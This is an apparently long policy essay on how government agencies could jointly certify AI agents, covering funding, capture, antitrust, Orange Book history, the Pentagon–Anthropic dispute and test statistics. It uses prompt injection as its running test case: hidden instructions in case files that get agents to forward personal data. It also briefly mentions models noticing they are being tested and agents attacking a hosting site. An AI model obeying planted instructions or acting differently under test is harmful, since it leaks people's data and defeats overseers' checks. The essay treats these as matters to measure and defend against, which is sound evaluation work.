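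According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself.

The group also had not settled how to divide the work with CAISI, which already tests some models. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more tests to the ones it runs. That could be useful if the authority tested different things, but if both tested for the same dangers, companies might quote whichever result looked better.

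The names under discussion show how small this field is. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's own testing center, according to 李. He may well be one of the best-qualified people for the job, but he would hold both positions while advising a body that judges OpenAI's models. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

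Meanwhile, on 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a lighter promise when they signed an accord with President Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* summarises the accord's four parts as monitoring models, having an internal verification team, hiring an outside auditor and making a board committee responsible. The accord is 308 words long and sets no deadlines or penalties.

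Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody must also be able to make the company fix the problems the testers find. Buyers can partly do this by refusing to buy, provided they see the test results.

### Keeping the money apart

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy tried to solve the funding problem in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published soon after the Hassabis essay. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They also worry that FINRA's public majority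 can erode as its public members acquire new conflicts of interest.

They would divide the work into three parts, each with separate finances:

- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for these.
- **Shared test tools.** The companies would pay for these, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks.
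- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public would do this. The article suggests pairing the research institute RAND, which has experience with classified work, with a group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which knows civil rights.

This arrangement uses industry money where it can do the least harm. A company that funds software for recording an agent's actions gains some influence over how the software works, but other people can inspect it. If the company instead funded the work of defining an acceptable failure, it could influence every later result, and outsiders might never notice.

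Companies would also promise, in the same agreement, several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones. At present a company decides on access one release at a time, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside evaluation can depend on a company's goodwill. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

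Nguyen and colleagues give no cost figures, so this estimate starts from the budgets of existing organisations. Writing specifications might cost as much as running all of CAISI, $10 million a year, and evaluation as much as running the British institute, about $80 million. The tools might add $30 million, which is a guess. The total of about $120 million is roughly a tenth of FINRA's planned operating expenses for 2026.

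The six companies whose leaders signed the September accord could each easily afford their share of the tools and the evaluation, about $18 million. However, the article does not say who would pay the evaluators. If the companies do, the credit-rating problem returns in a milder form, and they would at least have to pay into a common pool instead of hiring evaluators individually.

Finding the last $10 million may be harder, even though it is the smallest amount. Governments can provide it, but their money may bring problems like those at CAISI. Foundations can too, but some depend on the industry's success. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large part of OpenAI. The article overlooks public buyers as a source. A hundred of them paying $100,000 each would cover the specifications, and they have a practical use for the result.

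The article recommends certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a test result for one model soon goes out of date. This makes sense for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. But testers can measure how often a particular office agent leaks files, and its buyers need to know that. The six agencies should therefore adopt the separation of funding but keep testing products.

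### Capture by vendors and by buyers

A body is captured when it serves the interests of one group it deals with instead of the purpose in its charter. Vendors that capture it can weaken requirements, or make them so expensive that smaller rivals cannot comply. The second is harder to spot because it looks like strictness.

For example, in 1980 the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law, should permit plastic conduit for wiring in buildings. The vote was open to anybody who paid the membership fee, and makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and attend the annual meeting. The proposal to permit plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

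Open-source developers fear something similar from the planned Standards Authority. It would decide which models need an assessment, and the founding companies already have the staff to go through one. AI Central argues that the companies are writing rules they already satisfy, so that others will bear most of the cost when those rules become law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has likewise described the safety campaign as an attempt to dig a "moat" around the leading firms.

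The evidence for this motive is mixed. Hassabis would exempt smaller models, and the working group does not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the federal plan, according to 李, but their companies also have commercial reasons to oppose it. A rule can protect the public and still burden small firms. The agencies would do better to look at the rule's cost and effect than to argue about why somebody proposed it.

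Buyers can capture a body as well, even without acting in bad faith. Suppose the transport authority has already signed a five-year contract for an agent that leaks data in 2% of test cases, and the body's staff propose a limit of 1%. The authority will probably argue for a limit its agent can meet, such as 3%. The tax office, which wants a low price, may resist any requirement that only two expensive products meet.

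Political capture can be quicker, because a minister can replace an official or change a budget in a day. GSA's clause shows how a purchasing office can add a government's political aims to a security rule. Having members from several governments gives the body some protection, because a new president cannot give orders to a member city. But if one national agency pays half of the budget, the body may follow that agency's minister without being ordered to.

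### Competition law

Competitors who jointly decide which products are acceptable may break competition (antitrust) law. A maker of plastic conduit sued a steel company, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling in the plastic maker's favor. The court said that companies may try to persuade a standards body on the merits, but may not pack its meetings with their supporters.

The standards body itself can also be liable. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which publishes safety codes for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees, including a manager from the leading maker of a boiler safety device, had helped produce a letter suggesting that a small competitor's device broke the code. The leading maker's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The society was liable even though it had not approved the scheme, because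 the volunteers had used its authority.

Hassabis also suggests that his body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, which adds a legal complication. If competitors agree to release fewer products, or release them later, customers have less choice. Arguing that a slowdown would make people safer might not protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. A slowdown would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it.

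Ordinary standards work is easier to defend. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and they are more sympathetic when the process is open and balanced and allows appeals. A 2004 law also limits the damages standards bodies can face if they follow such procedures and notify the government, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

Public supervision can also help protect the body from antitrust claims. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust case against banks that sold new shares, partly because the SEC already regulated their conduct closely. The planned Standards Authority would not have that protection. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their disclosures and their containment of agents, but not over the authority.

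The six agencies run less risk because they don't sell AI. Even so, a small vendor that fails a test could complain that its large competitors wrote the test. The body should give vendors no vote, publish its reasons for each requirement, and forbid vendors from discussing prices or release dates when they meet.

### A board and a budget for the invented case

The agencies should create a non-profit public body by agreement among themselves. FINRA can rely on members' fees because the law requires brokers to join and the SEC oversees it. The six agencies have no such law or regulator, and an unsupervised industry body would leave the vendors in charge. A unit inside one ministry would be simpler to set up, but the other five agencies would have little protection from that ministry's politics.

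The board could have seven members. Two would be agency staff who run services that use AI agents, with these seats rotating among the agencies. Four would be independent specialists in fields such as testing and security, and one would represent the claimants, patients and residents whose files the agents handle. Nobody who awards contracts could serve on the board.

A panel with one person each from the national audit office, the accreditation body and a university could appoint the five outside members for a single five-year term. The agencies should not choose them, because the members would soon resemble the agencies, and neither should the board, given the complaints about FINRA. The outside members would accept no money from a vendor for two years before and after their terms.

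The board adopts requirements and appoints the director. The agencies keep control of the list of harms, and any two of them can still block a new requirement. No agency or board member can change a test result. A vendor that fails can appeal to three outsiders, who can order a new test but cannot issue a certificate.

The funding follows the Council on Foreign Relations design on a small scale. Suppose that $1.8 million of the body's $5 million annual running cost goes on shared test tools, such as simulated offices and software that records what an agent does. Vendors pay for the tools and the agencies pay for everything else:

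| Cost | Each year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements and specifying tests | $3.2 million | Six agencies |
| Running the shared tests | $1.0 million | Six agencies |
| Building and maintaining test tools | $1.8 million | Ten vendors |

Each agency pays $700,000 and spends another $300,000 on its own local tests, for a total of $1 million, the same as it would spend if it did all its testing itself. The agencies gain independence and shared expertise but save no money. They should split the bill equally for now, because charging the cities less would make the tax office pay more than it would outside the body. With nine members, each equal share would fall to about $467,000, and the cities could then get a discount.

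Vendors pay a levy in proportion to their sales. If the three large companies make 90% of sales, they pay an average of about $540,000 each, and the seven small firms pay an average of about $26,000 each. A vendor that wants a certificate signs a three-year agreement to pay the levy and give testers access to each new version. The body owns the tools, and vendors can inspect the software but not the held-out test cases. The body should build a reserve equal to a year's levy so that it can afford to fail a large vendor's product.

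The large vendors may add the levy to their prices. If they recovered all of it from these six buyers, each agency would pay $300,000 more a year and be worse off than if it had acted alone. The vendors would probably recover some of it from other customers, but the agencies should still compare prices before and after the levy begins.

One agency's departure could also lead others to leave. The remaining five would then pay $840,000 each, more than any of them would spend alone. The agreement should therefore require two years' notice, with payment throughout, to give the body time to find a replacement or cut its costs.

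The levy would cut the body's extra cost to each agency, compared with letting the tax office write the requirements, from $500,000 a year to $200,000. That seems worth paying for requirements that neither the tax office's minister nor its contract managers can change. If the three large vendors refuse to pay the levy, the agencies should look for three more members before they start. If they can't find them, they should ask the tax office to write the requirements.

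## Setting tests that vendors and the public can believe

If the tax office ended up writing the requirements for all six agencies, it would also specify the tests that determine which AI agents it can buy. A vendor whose agent failed might reasonably doubt those tests, and so might a claimant whose file leaked from an agent that had passed. An independent body would face milder doubts, but its members are buyers too.

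### When a buyer's test deserves belief

Buyers have good reasons to test honestly. If the benefits agency buys an agent that sends medical files to strangers, the agency must handle the complaints and lawsuits. It also knows its own work better than any laboratory does. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem after learning of it. A general safety test might count such refusals as successes, and only someone who knows the agency's work would see that they are failures.

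A buyer suffers from a product's faults only after buying it. Before that, the buyer may be in a hurry for a product to pass, for example because it has promised savings by April. Staff who like one supplier can choose test tasks that suit its product, and a buyer negotiating terms can use the threat of a bad result as leverage. A buyer without skilled testers can also reach the wrong result despite good intentions.

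US defence agencies in the 1980s checked their computers in two ways. A central office graded products against published criteria, and each agency certified its own systems for the place where it would use them. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) found that the agencies' certifications covered more, including staff, buildings and the connections between machines. However, they were more subjective and less rigorous, and standards varied between agencies, so the results were hard to reuse.

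A buyer's test is credible to the extent that the buyer could not have steered the result. The buyer should set the tasks and the pass mark before the products arrive, let people not involved in the purchase check both, and keep records so that another tester can repeat the work.

### The Orange Book

The central office's criteria were the Orange Book, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. Lipner explains in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Defense Department spent much of the 1970s funding its own secure operating systems, with little success. It then decided to publish criteria and evaluate products that companies were already selling. In 1981 it set up the National Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), and the center published the Orange Book in August 1983. Sheila Brand was the main author. Lipner was among the engineers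 from the government, its contractors and computer makers who contributed or reviewed drafts.

The grades ran from D, for products that earned nothing higher, up to A1. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting repeat evaluations of the same product:

| Grade | What it required, roughly | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict who reads their files | 1 |
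| C2 | The system also controls and records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "secret", whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The same, with a design that resists attack | 11 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The center both wrote the criteria and ran the evaluations, using teams of government staff and researchers from federally funded institutes. Vendors who had commented on the drafts thought they knew what would pass. An early draft had named an example product for most grades, with IBM's security software RACF as a candidate for C2. The center removed the examples before publication, and in 1984 it gave RACF the only C1 in the table. RACF apparently fell short of C2 because it did not make sure a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM could have anticipated this, since the requirement was in the text.

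Later disputes were harder to predict. The criteria required access controls on "named objects", for example, and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether a channel between two programs counted as one. The people who wrote the phrase had worked together for years and knew what they meant, but other people had to apply it. In 1988 an entry in the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". GSA has similarly reserved the right to assess models on factors of its own choosing.

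Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those grades. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

All this took time, and the center evaluated a product only after the vendor had built it, which delayed sales. The National Research Council found that by 1991 no computer had been rated with networking software included. Many customers added this software themselves, which voided the rating.

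The cost is less certain. Richard Smith, a security engineer whose company built products for evaluation, reports a vendor's informal estimate of $2.5 million for one B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s. Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* puts a roughly comparable European evaluation at about $1 million.

### What the government bought

The center expected vendors to start at C2 and move up, because it believed customers would want the higher grades. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because too few people would buy it. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system and then gave it to a consulting firm.

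Even the NSA did not always insist on its own grades. *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013) describes a machine that Smith's company built to pass email between secret and less secret networks. It was supposed to earn an A1, but it never completed the evaluation, partly because the NSA was unwilling to pay for it. The NSA adopted the machine anyway because it found the company's evidence convincing. The decision may have been sensible, but it would not have encouraged other vendors to pay for an A1.

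The government tried to create demand with a 1987 policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994. Lipner thinks the policy worked more or less by default, because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems and agencies could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Smith writes that the American government, unlike the British, did not enforce its requirement to buy evaluated products. Both can be right if agencies mostly complied by buying what they would have bought anyway.

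Britain would buy security products only if they had passed an evaluation under ITSEC, a set of criteria shared by several European countries. Smith counted 242 evaluations on American, British and Australian lists from 1984 to 1999. The average rose from three a year in the 1980s to 30 a year from 1994, and most of the increase came from ITSEC. In 1999, ITSEC accounted for 70% of the evaluations completed.

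The British purchasing rule probably contributed to this growth, because a vendor could not sell to the British government without passing an evaluation. It is hard to tell how much, because ITSEC evaluations were also cheaper, commercial laboratories ran them, and vendors could choose which security functions to have evaluated. Demand for firewalls was growing at the same time.

### What the Common Criteria changed

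The American center evaluated only American vendors' products, which encouraged other countries to develop their own criteria. Companies then had to pass more than one evaluation for the same product. Microsoft, for example, got a C2 rating for Windows NT in 1995 and an ITSEC rating in 1996. In 1998 five governments, including the American and British ones, agreed to accept many of each other's evaluations under a shared replacement, the Common Criteria. Commercial laboratories do the testing. Published profiles set requirements for particular kinds of product, such as firewalls or smart cards, so vendors no longer have to add features their customers don't need.

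Smith found 200 to 300 evaluations a year under the Common Criteria after 2007, compared with about five in a typical year under the Orange Book in the 1990s. But a mid-level evaluation still took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000, according to a 2006 report by Congress's audit office that Smith cites. He estimated that only 3% to 6% of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated, and many vendors tried evaluation once and gave up.

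More evaluations did not clearly make products safer either. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that evaluating a whole operating system was not worth the cost, and limited itself to tightly specified tests of particular features. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, although it made vendors take security more seriously and eventually led to international cooperation.

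The six agencies can learn from two problems at the Computer Security Center, which was skilled and not obviously biased towards a supplier. Its evaluators could reinterpret the criteria after a vendor had built its product, and the buyers they worked for often ignored the results. A shared body could avoid the first problem with narrow tests and published examples. To avoid the second, it needs buyers who will enforce their own purchasing rules.

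### Customer, reviewer and opponent

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a different worry, that a buyer may use a safety verdict to win an argument about a contract.

The Pentagon and US intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Before each new Claude model went into use, the Pentagon and the companies that hosted the model ran their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performed nor supervised.

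That autumn the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it didn't agree within three days. He said the Pentagon might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply the model. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

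Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, made the written case for the label in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and was increasingly hostile in the press. He also feared hidden biases and backdoors, but the government's file did not explain why the government's own tests would miss them. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

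Other parts of the government were dealing with Anthropic at the same time. CAISI reviewed its models under a voluntary agreement, as Godoy (2026) notes in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. News reports in April said that the NSA and NASA had begun using its new model, Mythos. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of its models for 18 days, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary. Curi (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was divided, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. CAISI's results could have embarrassed the Pentagon in court if they were good, or helped it if they were bad. Outsiders cannot check whether this affected the reviews, because CAISI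 had stopped publishing its assessments.

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the label, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. But Hegseth had issued a parallel label under a second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld that one by two votes to one on 25 September. The law Judge Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore did not need to find bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling, which described the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic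 does it".

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The appeals judges took seriously the fear that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude could make it refuse an authorised task during a military operation, and that people could die as a result. Any buyer might worry about refusals, but they can be tested for. The Pentagon's testers could have given its version of Claude several hundred authorised tasks and counted the refusals, and Anthropic could then have disputed the result or fixed the model. Such a test would not have settled whether Anthropic might tamper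 with a later version, although the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

The Pentagon was also free to buy from somebody else, as Judge Lin acknowledged. Ending the contract because of its terms would not have shown other buyers whether Claude was safe. Any of the six agencies can likewise refuse to sign if it dislikes a vendor's terms, but that refusal should not affect the vendor's certificate.

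### The May letter and the case for recusal

On 11 May, while both lawsuits over the label were still undecided, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a letter about federal contracts. It asked him to require a company to complete a safety evaluation based on CAISI's methods, and receive approval to release its model, before it could sell to the government. The group suggested applying this to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

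This would give companies a strong reason to cooperate with a center whose tests are now voluntary. It would also give an administration another way to punish a company, by withholding approval or delaying the review. The group anticipated some of this and suggested that reviewers step aside when their part of the government is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the company under review. It also wanted a public catalogue of methods and findings, independent experts alongside those from industry, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

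Recusal would have helped only partly in Anthropic's case. It would have removed Pentagon staff from a review, but reviewers in other departments worked for the same president, who had publicly ordered every agency to stop using the company's products. The public catalogue and the audits might do more, because they make it more likely that a reviewer who distorts a result gets caught.

The six agencies can make better use of recusal because they answer to different governments. If the transport authority sues a vendor, its staff should take no part in testing that vendor's agent, see no draft results and stay out of any appeal until the lawsuit ends. The other five agencies should continue the evaluation, because suspending it would let an agency keep a vendor off the market by suing it.

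### From a claim to a verdict

A credible test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "This agent protects personal data" is too vague. In the invented case, the body might instead test the claim that when version 4.2 of the agent handles case files containing a hidden instruction to forward personal data, it obeys in fewer than 1% of them. Everyone then knows which version was tested, in what situation, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many.

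The agencies supply the use cases. The hospital group contributes referral letters and the tax office contributes disputed assessments, with the names changed, and each reports how often it sees each kind of file. The five outside members of the board can set the pass mark, but the agencies should not, because an agency that already has a contract will want a pass mark that its supplier can meet. The charter's entry test requires trial results from at least two products, so the board members will have seen some numbers, but the staff should hide which vendors those numbers came from.

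People outside the body then review the test's validity, meaning whether it measures what the claim describes. An agent that never sends anything would pass the data test but be useless. The reviewers would add files the agent should forward, and the tester would report how often it wrongly refuses. The reviewers could also have two people score the same 50 records separately. If the scorers disagree about more than one or two records, the scoring rule needs rewriting.

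Reviewers should also look for failures that the test would miss. During the email project, Smith's company compared two teams over 90 days. One checked the machine against a formal description of its security, and the other ran ordinary tests. The ordinary testers found far more flaws, because the formal checks covered only the properties that somebody had written down. The body's testers could use some of their exploratory tests, which do not affect certificates, to try to break each agent in any way they like.

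Before testing begins, the body publishes the claim, the scoring rules and a dozen worked examples, including borderline ones. The Computer Security Center might have avoided some of its arguments if it had kept the examples from its early draft. When the staff have to interpret a rule, they publish the interpretation with a date and apply it only to products that vendors submit afterwards.

A vendor whose agent fails gets the records of the failed cases. It can argue to the appeal panel that an item was invalid, that the tester set the agent up wrongly or that somebody misapplied the scoring rule. The panel should normally rescore the existing records instead of ordering a new test, because a new test gives a bad product another chance to pass by luck. People who think an agent passed wrongly should be able to appeal too, because some of them, such as a patients' group that finds leaked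 letters, will have better evidence than most vendors.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent really does leak data in 1% of test files. The chance that it gets through n independent files without a leak is 0.99 to the power of n. For 100 files that is 37%, so a clean run of 100 proves little. To bring the chance down to 5%, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 files. If the agent handles all 299 without a leak, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Strictly, this means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would do so well at most 5% of the time.

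The 200 case files in the original invented test would therefore have been too few. Finding no leaks in 200 files shows only that the leak rate is below about 1.5%. The agent that leaked in 3 of the 200 had a measured rate of 1.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. The body should publish that range next to the result so that nobody treats an agent with three leaks as clearly worse than one with two.

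A rule that allows no failures is hard on good products. An agent that leaks in only 0.1% of files, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one leak in 299. A longer test can forgive a failure or two without letting more bad agents through:

| Files in the test | Leaks allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% rate passes |
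|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The middle row is probably the best trade-off. It adds 174 files and cuts the chance of wrongly failing the better agent from 26% to 8%, which matters most to small vendors because they can least afford to take the test again.

All these figures assume that the files are independent. Suppose the staff write 30 basic files and make ten versions of each by changing names and dates. If an agent that falls for one version falls for all ten, the tester has only 30 independent trials, not 300, and a clean run shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The validity reviewers should therefore count distinct situations rather than files.

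A failure rate also applies only to the kind of file tested. If the benefits agency's agent reads a million letters a year and 1,000 of them contain hidden instructions, a 1% failure rate on those letters means about ten leaks. The same rate on ordinary letters would mean almost 10,000. For ordinary letters the agency might want fewer than one leak in 100,000, but showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a leak. No tester will run that many by hand, so the agency should also install and test software that blocks messages to unapproved addresses.

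### Retakes

A vendor that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass by luck. An agent that fails on 1% of files has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-file test. If it takes the test ten times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If ten vendors each submit such an agent once, there is the same 40% chance that the body certifies at least one of them by mistake.

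The body can require a vendor to explain what it has changed before retaking the test. It can also make each attempt harder by adding files. If it allows three attempts a year, requiring no leaks across 408 files each time keeps the total chance of a lucky pass at about 5%. Ten attempts would require 528 files each time. The certificate should state how many times the vendor took the test, because a buyer may prefer an agent that passed on the first attempt.

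### Open methods and hidden items

In May 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that eClinicalWorks, which sells medical records software, would pay $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on a certification test. The government was paying doctors to use certified software. To be certified, software had to be able to look up standard drug codes. According to the department, the company knew which 16 codes the test needed and typed those into its program instead of connecting it to the full database. The department also said the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug combinations. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

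A tester who picked even one drug at random from the full database would very probably have caught this. The certifier missed it, and the case began with a technician who worked for New York City, one of the company's customers. Buyers who know a product can find faults that an official test misses, which is another reason to let them appeal a pass.

The obvious remedy is a held-out test, and Hassabis wants his proposed body to keep its tests hidden from developers. But secrecy makes it harder to hold the testers to account. If nobody outside the body can see the test items, a vendor cannot show that one was unfair, and the public cannot tell whether the test was too easy. A buyer who wants to punish a vendor could also use a secret test as a pretext.

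The body can keep only the test items secret, and only until it uses them. It publishes the method in advance, along with sample items that resemble the real ones. The validity reviewers and the appeal panel see everything under a confidentiality agreement. All ten vendors take the same 473 items in the same week. The body then publishes those items with the results and writes new ones for the next round. If each item costs $100 to write, an invented figure, replacing them all costs $47,300, which is less than the cost of writing one new requirement.

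The tester can still use old items to detect cheating, by mixing some into the next round and comparing scores on the old and new items. If an agent leaks in none of 200 published files but in 12 of 200 equally difficult new ones, the vendor has probably fitted it to the published test.

Many agents run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor could read the test items as the tester sends them. Using each item in only one round limits the damage. The body could also require a test environment that the vendor cannot monitor. This is feasible for some products, since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude.

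Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, even when the test items are kept secret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs of this than before. The test files should therefore look as much like real ones as possible, with the same spelling mistakes, missing pages and irrelevant attachments. The agencies are much better placed than a laboratory to supply such files.

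Some test items should stay secret for longer. If a hidden instruction defeats agents that are already in use, publishing it would help attackers. The body could give it to the affected vendors at once and publish it after they have fixed the problem or after 90 days, whichever comes first. If publishing it would still be dangerous after 90 days, the body should need the national audit office's approval to wait longer, since it might otherwise use delays to hide its own mistakes.

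## Choosing, assigning and paying the testers

The six invented agencies now have a test with a published method, a pass mark and hidden items. An outside tester still has to run it, and somebody has to choose and pay that tester. In most industries the company being tested does both, and also decides whether to rehire the tester the next year. A tester in this position can become lenient without taking a bribe, because it wants to be hired again.

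### When the customer picks the examiner

Car owners in New York State can choose which garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. The study is observational, and places with many garages may differ in other ways, but the lost customers suggest why a garage would be lenient.

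Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade. Two 2011 studies support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

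AI testers depend on vendors for access as well as fees. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The non-profit METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. Few non-profits could easily replace such a gift, though this does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

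Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators they use, and that no payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check in the forum's longer standard on independence misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. He is a harsh critic of the forum, but his last point is hard to answer with a disclosure form, because testers will still hope to be invited back even if everybody knows it.

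### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chooses and pays its auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They chose 233 at random to come under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

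- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
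- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

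Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. But the rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

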